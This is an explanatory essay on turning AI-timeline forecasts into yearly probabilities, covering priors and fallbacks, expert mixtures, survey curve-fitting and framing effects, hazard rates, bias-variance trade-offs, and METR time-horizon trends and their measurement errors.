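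This is right if the forecaster really has allowed for errors in the model. Many haven't, because it is easy to calculate a distribution from a model and forget to ask whether the model is sound. The remedy is to give the model a weight w and give the rest to a fallback, meaning the forecast that the person would make without the model:

p(k) = w × p_model(k) + (1 − w) × p_fallback(k)

Suppose the model gives 8% to each year from 2027 to 2036 and leaves 20% for later, so its median is 2033. The forecaster gives the model 75% weight and a fallback prior the other 25%. The median moves to 2034 if the fallback is 1% a year for a century, but to 2031 if it is 20% a year for five years. The direction of the shift depends on the fallback, as Harth argued in saying that doubt should return a forecaster to the prior, which need not have high entropy.

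The same correction makes some late forecasts earlier. A model that puts 5% on each year from 2057 to 2076 gives no chance of arrival before 2037. Giving the century-long fallback a 25% weight raises the chance of arrival in the next ten years to 2.5%. People have also cited uncertainty to argue for earlier dates. In a discussion of *The basic argument for AI safety*, one side held that reasonable uncertainty requires at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A critic answered that every single decade has a prior well below 1%. Such a prior would put the median more than 500 years away, which is itself a confident claim.

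Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, concludes that there is no default distribution to depart from. He disagrees with people who give AGI more than an 80% chance of arriving within ten years, but he wouldn't call them overconfident for that alone, because he considers the arguments for late dates just as sketchy as those for early ones. He still thinks people should form the best probabilities they can.

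Byrnes is right that neither side can claim a neutral starting point, since the ignorance priors, the record of other technologies and the compute priors each suggest a different one. Some forecasts are still better than others. An 80% chance within ten years requires a hazard rate of about 15% a year if the rate is constant. Forecasters should be able to give reasons for the rate they propose, whether it is 15% or 1% a year.

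### Ord's case for broad timelines

In a 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord defends wide distributions by arguing that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow range of dates. His argument does not rely on entropy. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. A forecaster with a narrow range must believe that those who disagree have almost no chance of seeing the matter more clearly, although among equals the other side does so about half the time.

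Ord adds that the experts' distributions are wide. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI soon, but his 80% interval for when AI will match top human experts runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. The mode of his forecast is 2028 and the median is 2030. In Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates, every 80% interval was at least fifty years wide.

Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. The probability averages nearly 9% a year from 2029 to 2032 and just over 3% a year over the following four years. The hazard rate also falls, from about 15% a year to about 10%. Kokotajlo's distribution is therefore wide but still weighted heavily toward the near term.

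His median has also moved by much less than the width of his interval. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he and Eli Lifland put their medians for this milestone about a year and a half earlier than they had three months before. In its next update, the project moved its dates only slightly earlier but reported more confidence in them.

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years away. This forecast combines two of the markers he suggested, the power to take over the world and a doubled pace of progress. He gives such AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years.

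| Years from 2026 | Probability in the period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 10% | 3.3% |
| 4 to 5 | 10% | 5% |
| 6 to 12 | 30% | 4.3% |
| 13 to 100 | 40% | 0.45% |

The remaining 10% lies beyond a hundred years. An average year before the median has about nine times the probability of an average year in the long period after it, so Ord's forecast is also weighted toward the near term. He differs from people with early medians mainly in how much probability he gives to distant years. By his figures, the most likely years come slightly after the next three.

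### Whether disagreement supports a mixture

In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but Ord notes that the three distributions overlapped substantially, and he thinks averaging them is a reasonable approach. Averaging the probabilities for each year produces a mixture distribution, which behaves differently from an average of the dates.

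Three hypothetical experts assign a milestone constant hazards of 15%, 5% and 2% a year, which put their medians in years 5, 14 and 35. An equal mixture of their forecasts has its median in year 12, earlier than the middle expert's. Its 80% interval runs from year 2 to year 66, compared with year 3 to year 45 for the middle expert. In this example, including the experts' disagreement adds probability at both ends and moves the median earlier. The overall hazard also falls over time, as it does in any mixture of different constant hazards, from 7.3% in year 1 to 4.7% in year 11.

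An equally weighted mixture of three experts' forecasts also gives every year at least a third of the probability that any one of them gave it. If the expert who turns out to be the best gave the actual year 9%, the mixture gave it at least 3%. A forecaster who uses only one expert's forecast may have given that year almost no probability. This is a good reason to mix forecasts when it is hard to tell who is right.

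The guarantee covers only the experts on the list. Yudkowsky objects to combining estimates that share a mistake, since combining them doesn't correct it. He also asks whose opinions should count. Humbali wants everyone to move toward the people he finds credible, but a different group would give a different median. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* says his own views depend heavily on whom he spoke to last, and that after talking with certain colleagues his median for superintelligence is decades away. A fixed mixture would stop his forecast from swinging after each conversation, but he would still have to choose the weights.

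Expert disagreement therefore supports a mixture when the experts are forecasting the same milestone, have partly independent reasons and seem about equally reliable. The 2023 forecasts meet the first condition, but Amodei's and Erdil's dates don't, because Amodei's is for a "country of geniuses" and Erdil's is for the automation of remote jobs. Averaging them would treat a difference in definitions as uncertainty about time. If the forecaster has found a serious flaw in one expert's reasoning, equal weights give that expert too much influence.

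### Probability and leverage

People may concentrate on the next few years because they think the milestone is likely to arrive then, or because they think their work would achieve more if it did. Ord suspects that much of the public disagreement about dates comes from confusing these two reasons. Those who worry about catastrophe talk about the next few years because an early arrival would matter so much, while more conservative people talk about the 10 to 20 years they consider more likely, and both can be right under Ord's own distribution.

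He recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world would be least prepared. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this, while people who already work on AI risk may do too much, to the point of betting on an early date. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect, but it keeps 80% of its expected value even with a 20% chance that AI transforms the world first. Founding a research field or an organisation can take longer still, but its benefits may grow for decades.

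One commenter agreed with Ord about wide distributions but argued that most people should still focus on early arrival. The commenter reasoned that each hour of work could do more good there, because fewer people work on the problem now, present conditions are easier to plan for, and an early arrival would be more dangerous. The commenter also thought that work aimed at early dates usually stays useful if AI arrives late, more so than the reverse. Another participant doubted that such work is harmless and accused AI companies of using the prospect of early arrival to justify pushing the technology forward.

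This dispute is partly about probability. If early arrival has probability p, and work for each case is useless in the other, work on the early case is the better choice when it achieves more than (1 − p)/p times as much as work on the late case. Ord gives a 20% chance of arrival within five years, so early-case work must achieve more than four times as much. The commenter gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, and at that probability early-case work only has to achieve more than late-case work. Full automation of AI research may come before Ord's milestone, so the two figures don't directly conflict. The threshold is also lower if early-case work remains useful when AI arrives late. If it keeps half its value, its expected value at 20% rises from 0.2 to 0.6 of its full value, and the threshold drops from four to about 1.3.

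None of this justifies raising p itself. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance and work on it would achieve five times as much as work on late arrival. The expected values are 0.2 × 5 = 1 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which favours the early case by 1.25 to 1. A forecaster who turned that ratio into a probability would report a 56% chance of early arrival. Applying the fivefold advantage to that 56% would then count it twice and favour the early case by 6.25 to 1. The forecaster would also accept even-odds bets on an event with a 20% chance, and lose four out of five of them. Work on AI risk can change the arrival date if it speeds up or slows down development, and a forecast should include that effect, but not the value of being prepared for an early arrival.

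## How a few stated dates become a yearly distribution

Most forecasters state only two or three points, such as the years by which they give the milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and a curve fills in the other years. The next few years often fall before the first stated point, so their probabilities can depend as much on the choice of curve as on the forecaster's opinion.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If these are year-end dates, each year from 2028 to 2034 gets an average probability of 3.6%, and each year from 2035 to 2045 gets 2.3%. The three points don't specify how to spread the first 25% over the years through 2027, or what dates, if any, to assign to the last 25%.

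Some surveys report only one point on the distribution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. A forecaster who gives each year from 2027 to 2034 one eighth of the probability would report that date, and so would one who splits nearly all of it evenly between 2030 and 2031.

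### The gamma fit

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when AI will reach various milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. For each milestone, a respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each set of three pairs, then averaged the fitted curves.

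A gamma distribution makes the probability density at waiting time t proportional to

t^(a−1) × e^(−t/θ)

Fitting the curve means finding the shape, a, and the scale, θ, that minimise the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and the curve. When a is a whole number, the curve describes the wait for the a-th of a series of events that occur at random at a constant average rate. For example, a = 3 could describe the wait for a third breakthrough. When a = 1, the hazard is constant. When a is above 1, the hazard starts at zero and rises towards 1/θ, so the first years get little probability.

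When asked how long it would take for machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, survey respondents gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90% (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). A gamma curve with a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 16 years fits all three answers to within roughly half a percentage point. It implies a 0.9% chance of reaching the milestone in the first year.

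Many individual answers fit much worse, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every set of three points. In one case Adamczewski examined, the respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The bad misses are all at the 10% or 90% point, and a miss at the 10% point distorts the near-term forecast. When Adamczewski used curves that match all three points exactly, the survey's combined forecast hardly changed, so the choice of curve matters little for an average of many people, though it matters far more for one person's forecast.

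### Four curves through the same points

In the next table, the gamma, lognormal and logistic curves all give a 10% chance by year 5 and 50% by year 20. A lognormal is a bell curve when waiting time is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and a logistic is a symmetrical, bell-like curve on an ordinary scale. The step function spreads probability evenly between stated points, so it can also match the 90% chance by year 50.

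| Curve | Year 1 | Year 5 | Total by year 10 | Reaches 90% in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 1.0% | 2.6% | 24% | Year 53 |
| Lognormal | 0.3% | 3.2% | 26% | Year 80 |
| Logistic | 0.8% | 1.2% | 19% | Year 35 |
| Step function | 2.0% | 2.0% | 23% | Year 50 |

The step function and the lognormal are based on the same forecaster's statement about the first five years, but the step function gives year 1 seven times as much probability. The lognormal gives almost no probability to immediate arrival because, on a logarithmic scale, a one-year wait is as far below 20 years as a 400-year wait is above it.

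The logistic puts 5.1% of its probability on dates that have already passed, which leaves only 4.9% for the first five years instead of the 10% the forecaster stated. Moving that 5.1% into year 1 would raise the year's probability to 5.8% only because of the shape of the curve.

A participant in the forum thread *What's a good probability distribution family* called the lognormal a good first guess but thought it gave too little probability to very early and very late dates. They guessed that a forecast built from actual causes would beat any simple curve by only one or two bits, meaning it would give two to four times as much probability to what happens. That is modest for a whole forecast, but a sevenfold difference in the coming year's probability is larger, so any opinion about the next year or two is worth stating as an extra point.

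### Combining many people's curves

To combine respondents' curves, AI Impacts takes the mean of their probabilities for each date, while Adamczewski takes the median. If three people give a milestone chances of 60%, 5% and 1% of being reached by 2030, the mean is 22% and the median is 5%. In the survey data, the median curve always starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, so the median curve gives less weight to the near term.

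His preferred summary uses medians and combines the question about tasks with a similar one about occupations. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, while the published curve for tasks alone reached 20% by 2031. Both changes contribute to that gap. He has very low confidence that the median is the better method. For near years, the mean has the advantage of keeping the probability that a minority of respondents puts on early arrival, but it also keeps careless early answers.

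Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which responds more strongly to extreme opinions. It combines 1% and 10% into 3.2%, and 0.1% and 10% into 1.0%, while the ordinary mean gives about 5% in both cases. The geometric mean failed on the survey data because many respondents gave exactly 0% or 100%, and one such answer can determine the combined result.

### Asking for a date or for a probability

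AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, say how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it arrives within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. If people had settled beliefs, both questions would produce the same probability curve.

| Years ahead | Median chance, people asked for dates | Median chance, people asked for probabilities |
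|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | not asked |
| 10 | not asked | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | not asked | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | not asked |

Asking people for dates rather than probabilities puts more weight on the near term. By these medians, the first 10% of probability is spread over five years instead of ten, or 2% a year instead of 1%. After fitting and averaging, Grace and colleagues' combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 17 years among people asked for dates and in 34 years among people asked for probabilities.

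Other surveys found similar effects. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues found that asking for dates shortened the forecast waits by 57%. An earlier AI Impacts paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), reported that wording affected the answers to all its prediction questions. It found no clear guidance on which wording is more accurate, so it averaged the two. Averaging is a reasonable compromise, but the result would still be wrong if both wordings erred in the same direction.

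Changing what the question describes has an even larger effect. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance that they could do every occupation only by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were closer together, at 2027 and 2037. In a survey round conducted in December 2024, the even-chance dates were 2042 and 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial publication Portfolio.

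Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the occupations date should be no later than the tasks date. Grace and colleagues don't know why the occupations date is so much later. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations question came after respondents had thought about truck drivers, surgeons and the job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Adamczewski checked 20 papers that cite the survey and found seven that quoted either date. Six gave only the tasks date, so readers mostly see the earlier forecast.

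### A dip in Cotra's 2022 figures

Stated points can also imply a pattern that the forecaster never intended. In 2022 Cotra moved her forecast for transformative AI earlier, and a commenter read her new figures as 10% by 2026, 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036. The total always rises, so nothing looks wrong until each period is converted to a yearly hazard, using the survival probabilities at its start and end:

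1 − (S_end / S_start)^(1/years)

From 2026 to 2030, for example, survival falls from 0.90 to 0.85, and 1 − (0.85/0.90)^(1/4) is 1.4%.

| Period | Probability added | Average per year | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2026 | 10% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 2026 to 2030 | 5% | 1.25% | 1.4% |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20% | 3.3% | 4.4% |

The hazard halves and then triples. Another participant suggested that growth in computing power might run out before 2026, which could justify the early bump and the fall after it. The later rise needs a separate cause, such as new chip factories opening after 2030 or a new method that takes a decade to mature, and a forecaster who believes in both causes can keep the dip.

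Otherwise the forecaster should move one of the points. The commenter proposed reaching 10% in 2027 or 2028 instead of 2026, because the 2026 figure seemed less carefully considered than the others. Moving it to 2028 makes the hazards 1.7%, 2.8% and 4.4%, and lowers the chance of arrival by 2026 to about 7%. Someone else objected that this loses the intuition behind the original 10%. To preserve it, the forecaster could instead raise the 2030 figure from 15% to 19%, which gives hazards of 2.6%, 2.6% and 3.6%. Both changes remove the dip but give different near-term probabilities, so the forecaster should keep whichever figure has the better reasons behind it.

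### How wide to make the bins

Probabilities for periods of different lengths can mislead even when they are coherent. In Ord's division of Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term, the current term got less probability than the next only because it had about three years left, and both averaged roughly 9% a year. The current calendar year is also a partial period. In early October 2026, less than a quarter of the year remains, so a forecaster who expects 4% a year should give the rest of 2026 about 1%. "By 2027" is ambiguous because it can mean by the start or by the end of that year.

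Wide bins hide changes within them. In the earlier compute example, a single bin for 2027 to 2036 would suggest 3.2% a year and hide the drop from 5.8% to 1.5% after 2030.

Monthly bins are too fine. A hazard of 5% a year is about 0.43% a month, and few forecasters have any reason to give March a different figure from April. One-year bins usually suffice for the next decade, and wider bins after that, as long as a bin boundary falls wherever the forecaster expects the pace to change.

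### Two peaks and an open end

A forecaster may think that present methods will either succeed soon or run into an obstacle that takes decades to overcome. Suppose each case has a 50% chance. If present methods succeed, the milestone arrives sometime from 2027 through 2034. If they don't, it arrives sometime from 2045 through 2084. Within each period, every year is equally likely. The combined forecast gives 6.25% a year from 2027 through 2034, nothing from 2035 through 2044, and 1.25% a year from 2045 through 2084.

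A forecaster might give present methods a 50% chance of working, expect the milestone not to arrive from 2035 to 2044, and report a median of 2034 and a 90% date of 2076. A step function through those two dates assigns a probability of about 1% to each year in that gap. A gamma curve can't show the gap either, because it never has two peaks. Lowering the chance that present methods work from 50% to 49% also moves the median from 2034 to 2045. The forecaster should publish both cases, present methods working and not working, with the probability of each.

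The last bin usually has no end date. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013, let respondents choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". Across all groups, the median year for a 90% chance of human-level AI was 2075, but the mean was 2183. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean wait for a 90% chance that machines could do every task was about 457,000 years. The researchers entered "never" as 100 million years, so one such answer in about 220 would be enough to produce that mean.

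A gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so it assigns no probability to the milestone never arriving. The forecaster can set aside a probability for "never", fit the curve to the cases where the milestone arrives, and multiply the curve's yearly probabilities by 1 − p(never). Probability on very late dates may also reflect something other than a view about those dates. *My AI Opinions*, for example, explains its 25% after 2045 partly as a residual chance of being fundamentally wrong. A single entry, "after 2045 or never", is more accurate here than a curve, which would add a yearly pattern that the paper didn't give.

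### How Metaculus collects and combines dates

Metaculus, a forecasting website, collects a whole probability curve from each forecaster. For a date question, the forecaster uses sliders to place one or more bell-shaped components on a timeline and gives each a weight, so the forecast can have two peaks. If the question has an open upper end, forecasters can put some probability after the last date shown. That probability covers both late arrival and "never" unless the question separates them.

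Metaculus has combined forecasts for these questions by averaging the individual distributions, giving more weight to recent forecasts. The result is a mixture, like AI Impacts' average. The published median date can move even if nobody changes their mind, because newcomers' forecasts count for more than older ones.

### A procedure for one forecaster

The example in these steps uses the median survey answers from the framing table, as if one person had given both sets.

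1. Fix the test for the milestone, the date of the forecast and the share for "never". The example sets that share at zero.
2. Answer in both ways: name the years for 10%, 50% and 90%, then give the chance by several fixed years. Make sure the chances are cumulative. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers from 206 people because the stated chance fell as the years passed.
3. Fill in each set evenly between its points and average the two. In the example, this gives 7.5% by year 5, 17% by year 10, 40% by year 20 and 63% by year 40.
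4. Convert each period to a yearly hazard. Here the hazards are 1.5%, 2.1%, 3.2% and 2.4%.
5. Name a cause for every rise and fall. If there isn't one, move the point with the weakest reasons behind it. The fall after year 20 could reflect a belief that a milestone still missing by then must be unusually hard.
6. If the causes describe two different futures, make a list for each and combine the lists using their weights.
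7. Divide each period's probability by its length to get yearly figures, which here are 1.5%, 1.8%, 2.3% and 1.2%. Leave the remaining 37% as one entry for later years.
8. Compare the first two years with what a gamma or lognormal curve would give them. If the difference would change a decision, state those years directly.

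## How the prior trades bias against variance

When a forecaster combines a prior over years with new evidence, such as a trend in test results that points to a particular date, the prior pulls the estimate away from that date and toward its own centre. This reduces the estimate's variance, because a fluke in the evidence moves it less, but adds bias if the prior is centred on the wrong year.

Statisticians call an estimating method's average error in one direction its bias. Its variance measures how widely the estimates would scatter around their own average. Together they make up the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth:

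mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a method estimates a wait of 8 years half the time and 12 years the other half, and the true wait is 7 years. The average estimate is 10 years, so the bias is 3 and its square is 9. Each estimate is 2 years from that average, so the variance is 4. The mean squared error is the sum of the squared bias and the variance, 13, which is also the average of the squared errors, 1 and 25.

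### What varies when the event happens once

A milestone is first reached only once, so it isn't obvious what these averages are taken over. Forecasters can hold the arrival date fixed and average over the different evidence they might have seen. If developers had released other models, or testers had chosen other tasks, the trend would have pointed to a different year. Forecasters can also treat the milestone as one draw from a class of similar milestones and average the errors over the class.

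A forecaster can estimate the first kind of scatter by resampling the data. Bias is harder to estimate because doing so requires knowing the truth. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) write in *Bias, Information, Noise* that separating bias from random error is difficult and perhaps impossible in forecasts of a single event, but they show how to do it across many events.

Measuring errors in the natural logarithm of the waiting time also helps, because under the repaired version of Laplace's rule the mean wait is infinite, so an average error in years would be infinite too. The logarithm of the wait has a finite mean and a standard deviation of about 1.8. On this scale, estimating 10 years when the truth is 5 is as large an error as estimating 40 when the truth is 20. The forecaster still has to set aside any probability assigned to "never" first, as with a mean in years.

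### A prior centred on 20 years when the truth is 5

Suppose a trend gives an unbiased estimate of the wait, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in log years. One standard deviation is about a factor of two, so if the true wait is 5 years, about two thirds of estimates will fall between 2.5 and 10 years. With no prior, the mean squared error is 0.7², or 0.49.

Now add a prior with its centre at 20 years. If both the prior and the trend's errors follow bell curves on the log scale, Bayes' rule gives the trend a weight of

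w = (prior's standard deviation)² / [(prior's standard deviation)² + 0.7²]

and gives the prior's centre the remaining 1 − w. A broad prior, with a standard deviation of 1.4, leaves the trend a weight of 80%. The prior's centre is too late by ln(20/5), or 1.39, and the estimate inherits a fifth of that error, so the squared bias is about 0.08. The variance falls to 0.8² × 0.49, or 0.31. The total is 0.39, which is better than using no prior, although the prior's centre is four times too late.

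A narrow prior, with a standard deviation of 0.35, leaves the trend only 20% of the weight in the forecast. The forecast's variance falls almost to zero, but its squared bias rises to 1.23.

| Prior centred on 20 years | Weight on the trend | Mean squared error if the truth is 5 years | Mean squared error if the truth is 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Broad (1.4) | 80% | 0.39 | 0.31 |
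| Narrow (0.35) | 20% | 1.25 | 0.02 |

With the narrow prior and a true wait of 5 years, a typical estimate is 15 years. If the priors are instead centred on 5 years and the true wait is 20, both give estimates that are too early, typically 6.6 years for the narrow one. The errors are the same as before, 0.39 for the broad prior and 1.25 for the narrow one, so this arithmetic doesn't favour late priors over early ones.

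A prior reduces the error as long as the squared distance between its centre and the truth, in log years, is less than the trend's variance plus twice the prior's variance. The broad prior meets this condition if the true wait is between about 2.4 and 163 years, and the narrow one only if it is between 8.5 and 47. The best width equals the distance between the centre and the truth, which is why a width of 1.4 worked so well when that distance was 1.39.

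Nobody knows that distance in advance, but a forecaster can consider how far similar milestones tend to fall from the centre and how much error the wrong prior would add. If they typically miss the centre by 1.4, the average error is 0.39 with the broad prior and 1.27 with the narrow one. If they typically miss by 0.35, it is 0.32 with the broad prior and 0.10 with the narrow one. Choosing the narrow prior by mistake therefore adds about 0.88 to the average error, while choosing the broad one by mistake adds only 0.22. A forecaster who is unsure of the width should lean toward the broad prior, or use a hyperprior that puts weight on both.

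By the same arithmetic, an ignorance prior adds little once there is a usable trend. After 70 years of failure, the repaired rule gives a median wait of 70 more years, which is 14 times too long if the true wait is 5. If we treat the rule's distribution as a bell curve with the same standard deviation, 1.8, it gets a weight of only 13%, and the error is about 0.49, the same as with no prior.

### Which years of a trend to extend

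The trend estimate in this example was unbiased, but an estimate from real data can be biased too, and the forecaster partly controls that bias by choosing which years of data to use. The best-known trend in AI forecasting comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The length of a task is the time a skilled human needs to complete it.

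In January, METR (2026) published estimates based on 228 tasks, most of them in software and research engineering. By these estimates, the time horizon had doubled every 89 days among models released since 2024, every 131 days since 2023 and every 196 days since 2019. The last figure combines new estimates with older ones for models that METR didn't retest.

To turn these into dates, we can start from a horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, when METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and set a target of 2,000 hours, roughly one working year. The target is 125 times the starting horizon, or just under seven doublings.

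| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | Late 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | Autumn 2028 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | Late 2029 |

The gap between the first and last dates, two years here, is wider for more distant targets. For a working month of 167 hours, the same trends give January 2027 and January 2028, which are only one year apart. A poor choice of window can therefore cause the largest errors in forecasts of very distant milestones.

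If the pace of progress changed in 2024, a line through all the data since 2019 averages the old pace with the new one, and its date will be too late. A line through the recent data avoids this bias but has fewer models and a shorter span from which to measure the slope. In the standard formula for a fitted line, the variance of the slope is proportional to

1 / (number of models × length of window²)

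If models appear at a steady rate, the variance of the estimated growth rate shrinks with the cube of the window's length, so a two-year window gives a standard error about 1.8 times that of a three-year window. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and that uncertainty alone spreads the 2,000-hour date from March 2028 to April 2029. METR gave no interval for the trend since 2024, but widening the uncertainty by a factor of 1.8 suggests roughly 71 to 120 days, or dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. This estimate is rough because it assumes that each model's measurement error is independent, even though METR tests the models on the same tasks.

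Changing the tasks shows the scatter more directly. When METR moved to its new task suite, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days and the one since 2023 fell from 165 to 131, both drops of about a fifth. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that stability is partly artificial because both versions used the same estimates for the earliest models.

### Whether the pace really changed

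METR noticed the faster recent growth in its original 2025 paper. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes its comment that the gap from the older trend was "difficult to distinguish from noise", though the gap persisted under other scoring methods. METR suggested this might be because companies had begun training models to carry out long sequences of actions. That change could raise the growth rate permanently, or it could produce a one-time gain from easy improvements, after which growth would slow. METR thought a permanent rise was more likely.

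Later measurements support using the shorter window. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) estimated about sixfold growth over the nine months since its paper. A seven-month doubling time would have given a factor of 2.4. But one period of fast growth can't show how long the faster pace will last.

Even the window that starts in 2024 may now be too long. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR study of Anthropic's internal data. The study found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, so a return to the normal pace could look like an acceleration. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful,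 so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

A forecaster can combine a long window with a short one by using the long-run growth rate as the centre of a prior and the recent rate as noisy evidence, as in the shrinkage example. The trend since 2019 is 1.9 doublings a year, and the trend since 2024 is 4.1. If METR's interval is read as a 95% interval, the rough scaling above gives the recent rate a standard deviation of about 0.54 doublings a year.

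If the forecaster thinks that the pace over a few years typically differs from the long-run average by one doubling a year, the recent rate gets a weight of 78%. The combined doubling time is then 101 days, and the 2,000-hour date is February 2028. If the typical difference is only a quarter of a doubling a year, the recent rate gets 18%, and the date moves to April 2029. The two inputs aren't fully independent, because the long trend includes the recent models, but the calculation still shows that people who argue about windows disagree about how often the pace of AI progress changes.

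### Errors in the time horizons themselves

The choice of window matters less if the newest measurements are unreliable, because every window ends with them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. METR reported Mythos Preview's horizon as at least 16 hours, so the starting point in the table is a lower bound at the edge of what the tests could measure. In February, a progress report by METR (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated.

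The scatter was large even below that limit. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported an error in how it estimated models' horizons. It fits a curve to each model's success rate as tasks get longer, and an unnecessary term in the fitting procedure had made all the curves too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing the term on 3 March cut recent horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

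The January doubling times predate this correction. The horizon grew by about six and a half doublings from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model in that release. Lowering the horizon at the end of the trend by 20% removes a third of a doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time from 131 days to about 138 and delay the 2,000-hour date by about seven weeks. New models have since offset this. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, using results up to April 2026, reports doubling times of about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days over the whole record.

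METR thinks its choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than its choice of curve. The mix of tasks can often double or halve a horizon. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of research-engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks.

Random errors in task lengths can bias horizon estimates. Only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more had times from people who completed them, and METR estimated the rest. By its analysis, 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest-rated tasks therefore probably include many that METR rated too long, and a model that solves them appears to have a longer horizon than it does. One correction lowers the top horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out reductions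 anywhere from zero to 60%. At a fixed growth rate, starting 30% lower delays the 2,000-hour date by six to fourteen weeks, depending on the window.

METR revised the measure again in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty et al., *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow from 40 hours in September 2026 to 2,000 hours around May 2028, which falls between the dates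 from the two shorter windows in the table.

No choice of window removes the bias from tests that differ from the milestone. METR's original tasks are easy to check, and models do worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data that companies have published about their own use of AI. He estimates that the real research tasks models complete 80% of the time are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. The horizons projected from METR's tests were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

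A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, a milestone defined by real work would arrive 15 months later on the trend from the shortest window and 32 months later on the trend from the longest. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. The size of the gap is uncertain because his comparison depends on his adjustments and on horizons inferred from a general capability index. But the gap is larger than any of METR's statistical corrections, and more data from the same kind of tests wouldn't reduce it.

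### What near-term weighting costs if the milestone is late

Mean squared error judges a single estimated date. To judge a whole list of yearly probabilities, forecasters use a scoring rule. The logarithmic score takes the probability p that the forecast gave to the year in which the milestone arrived and charges

log₂(1/p)

bits, so a lower score is better. A uniform prior over 50 years costs 5.6 bits whichever of those years turns out to be right. A constant hazard of 10% a year gives year 3 a probability of 8.1% and costs 3.6 bits if the milestone arrives then. It gives year 30 only 0.47%, which costs 7.7 bits.

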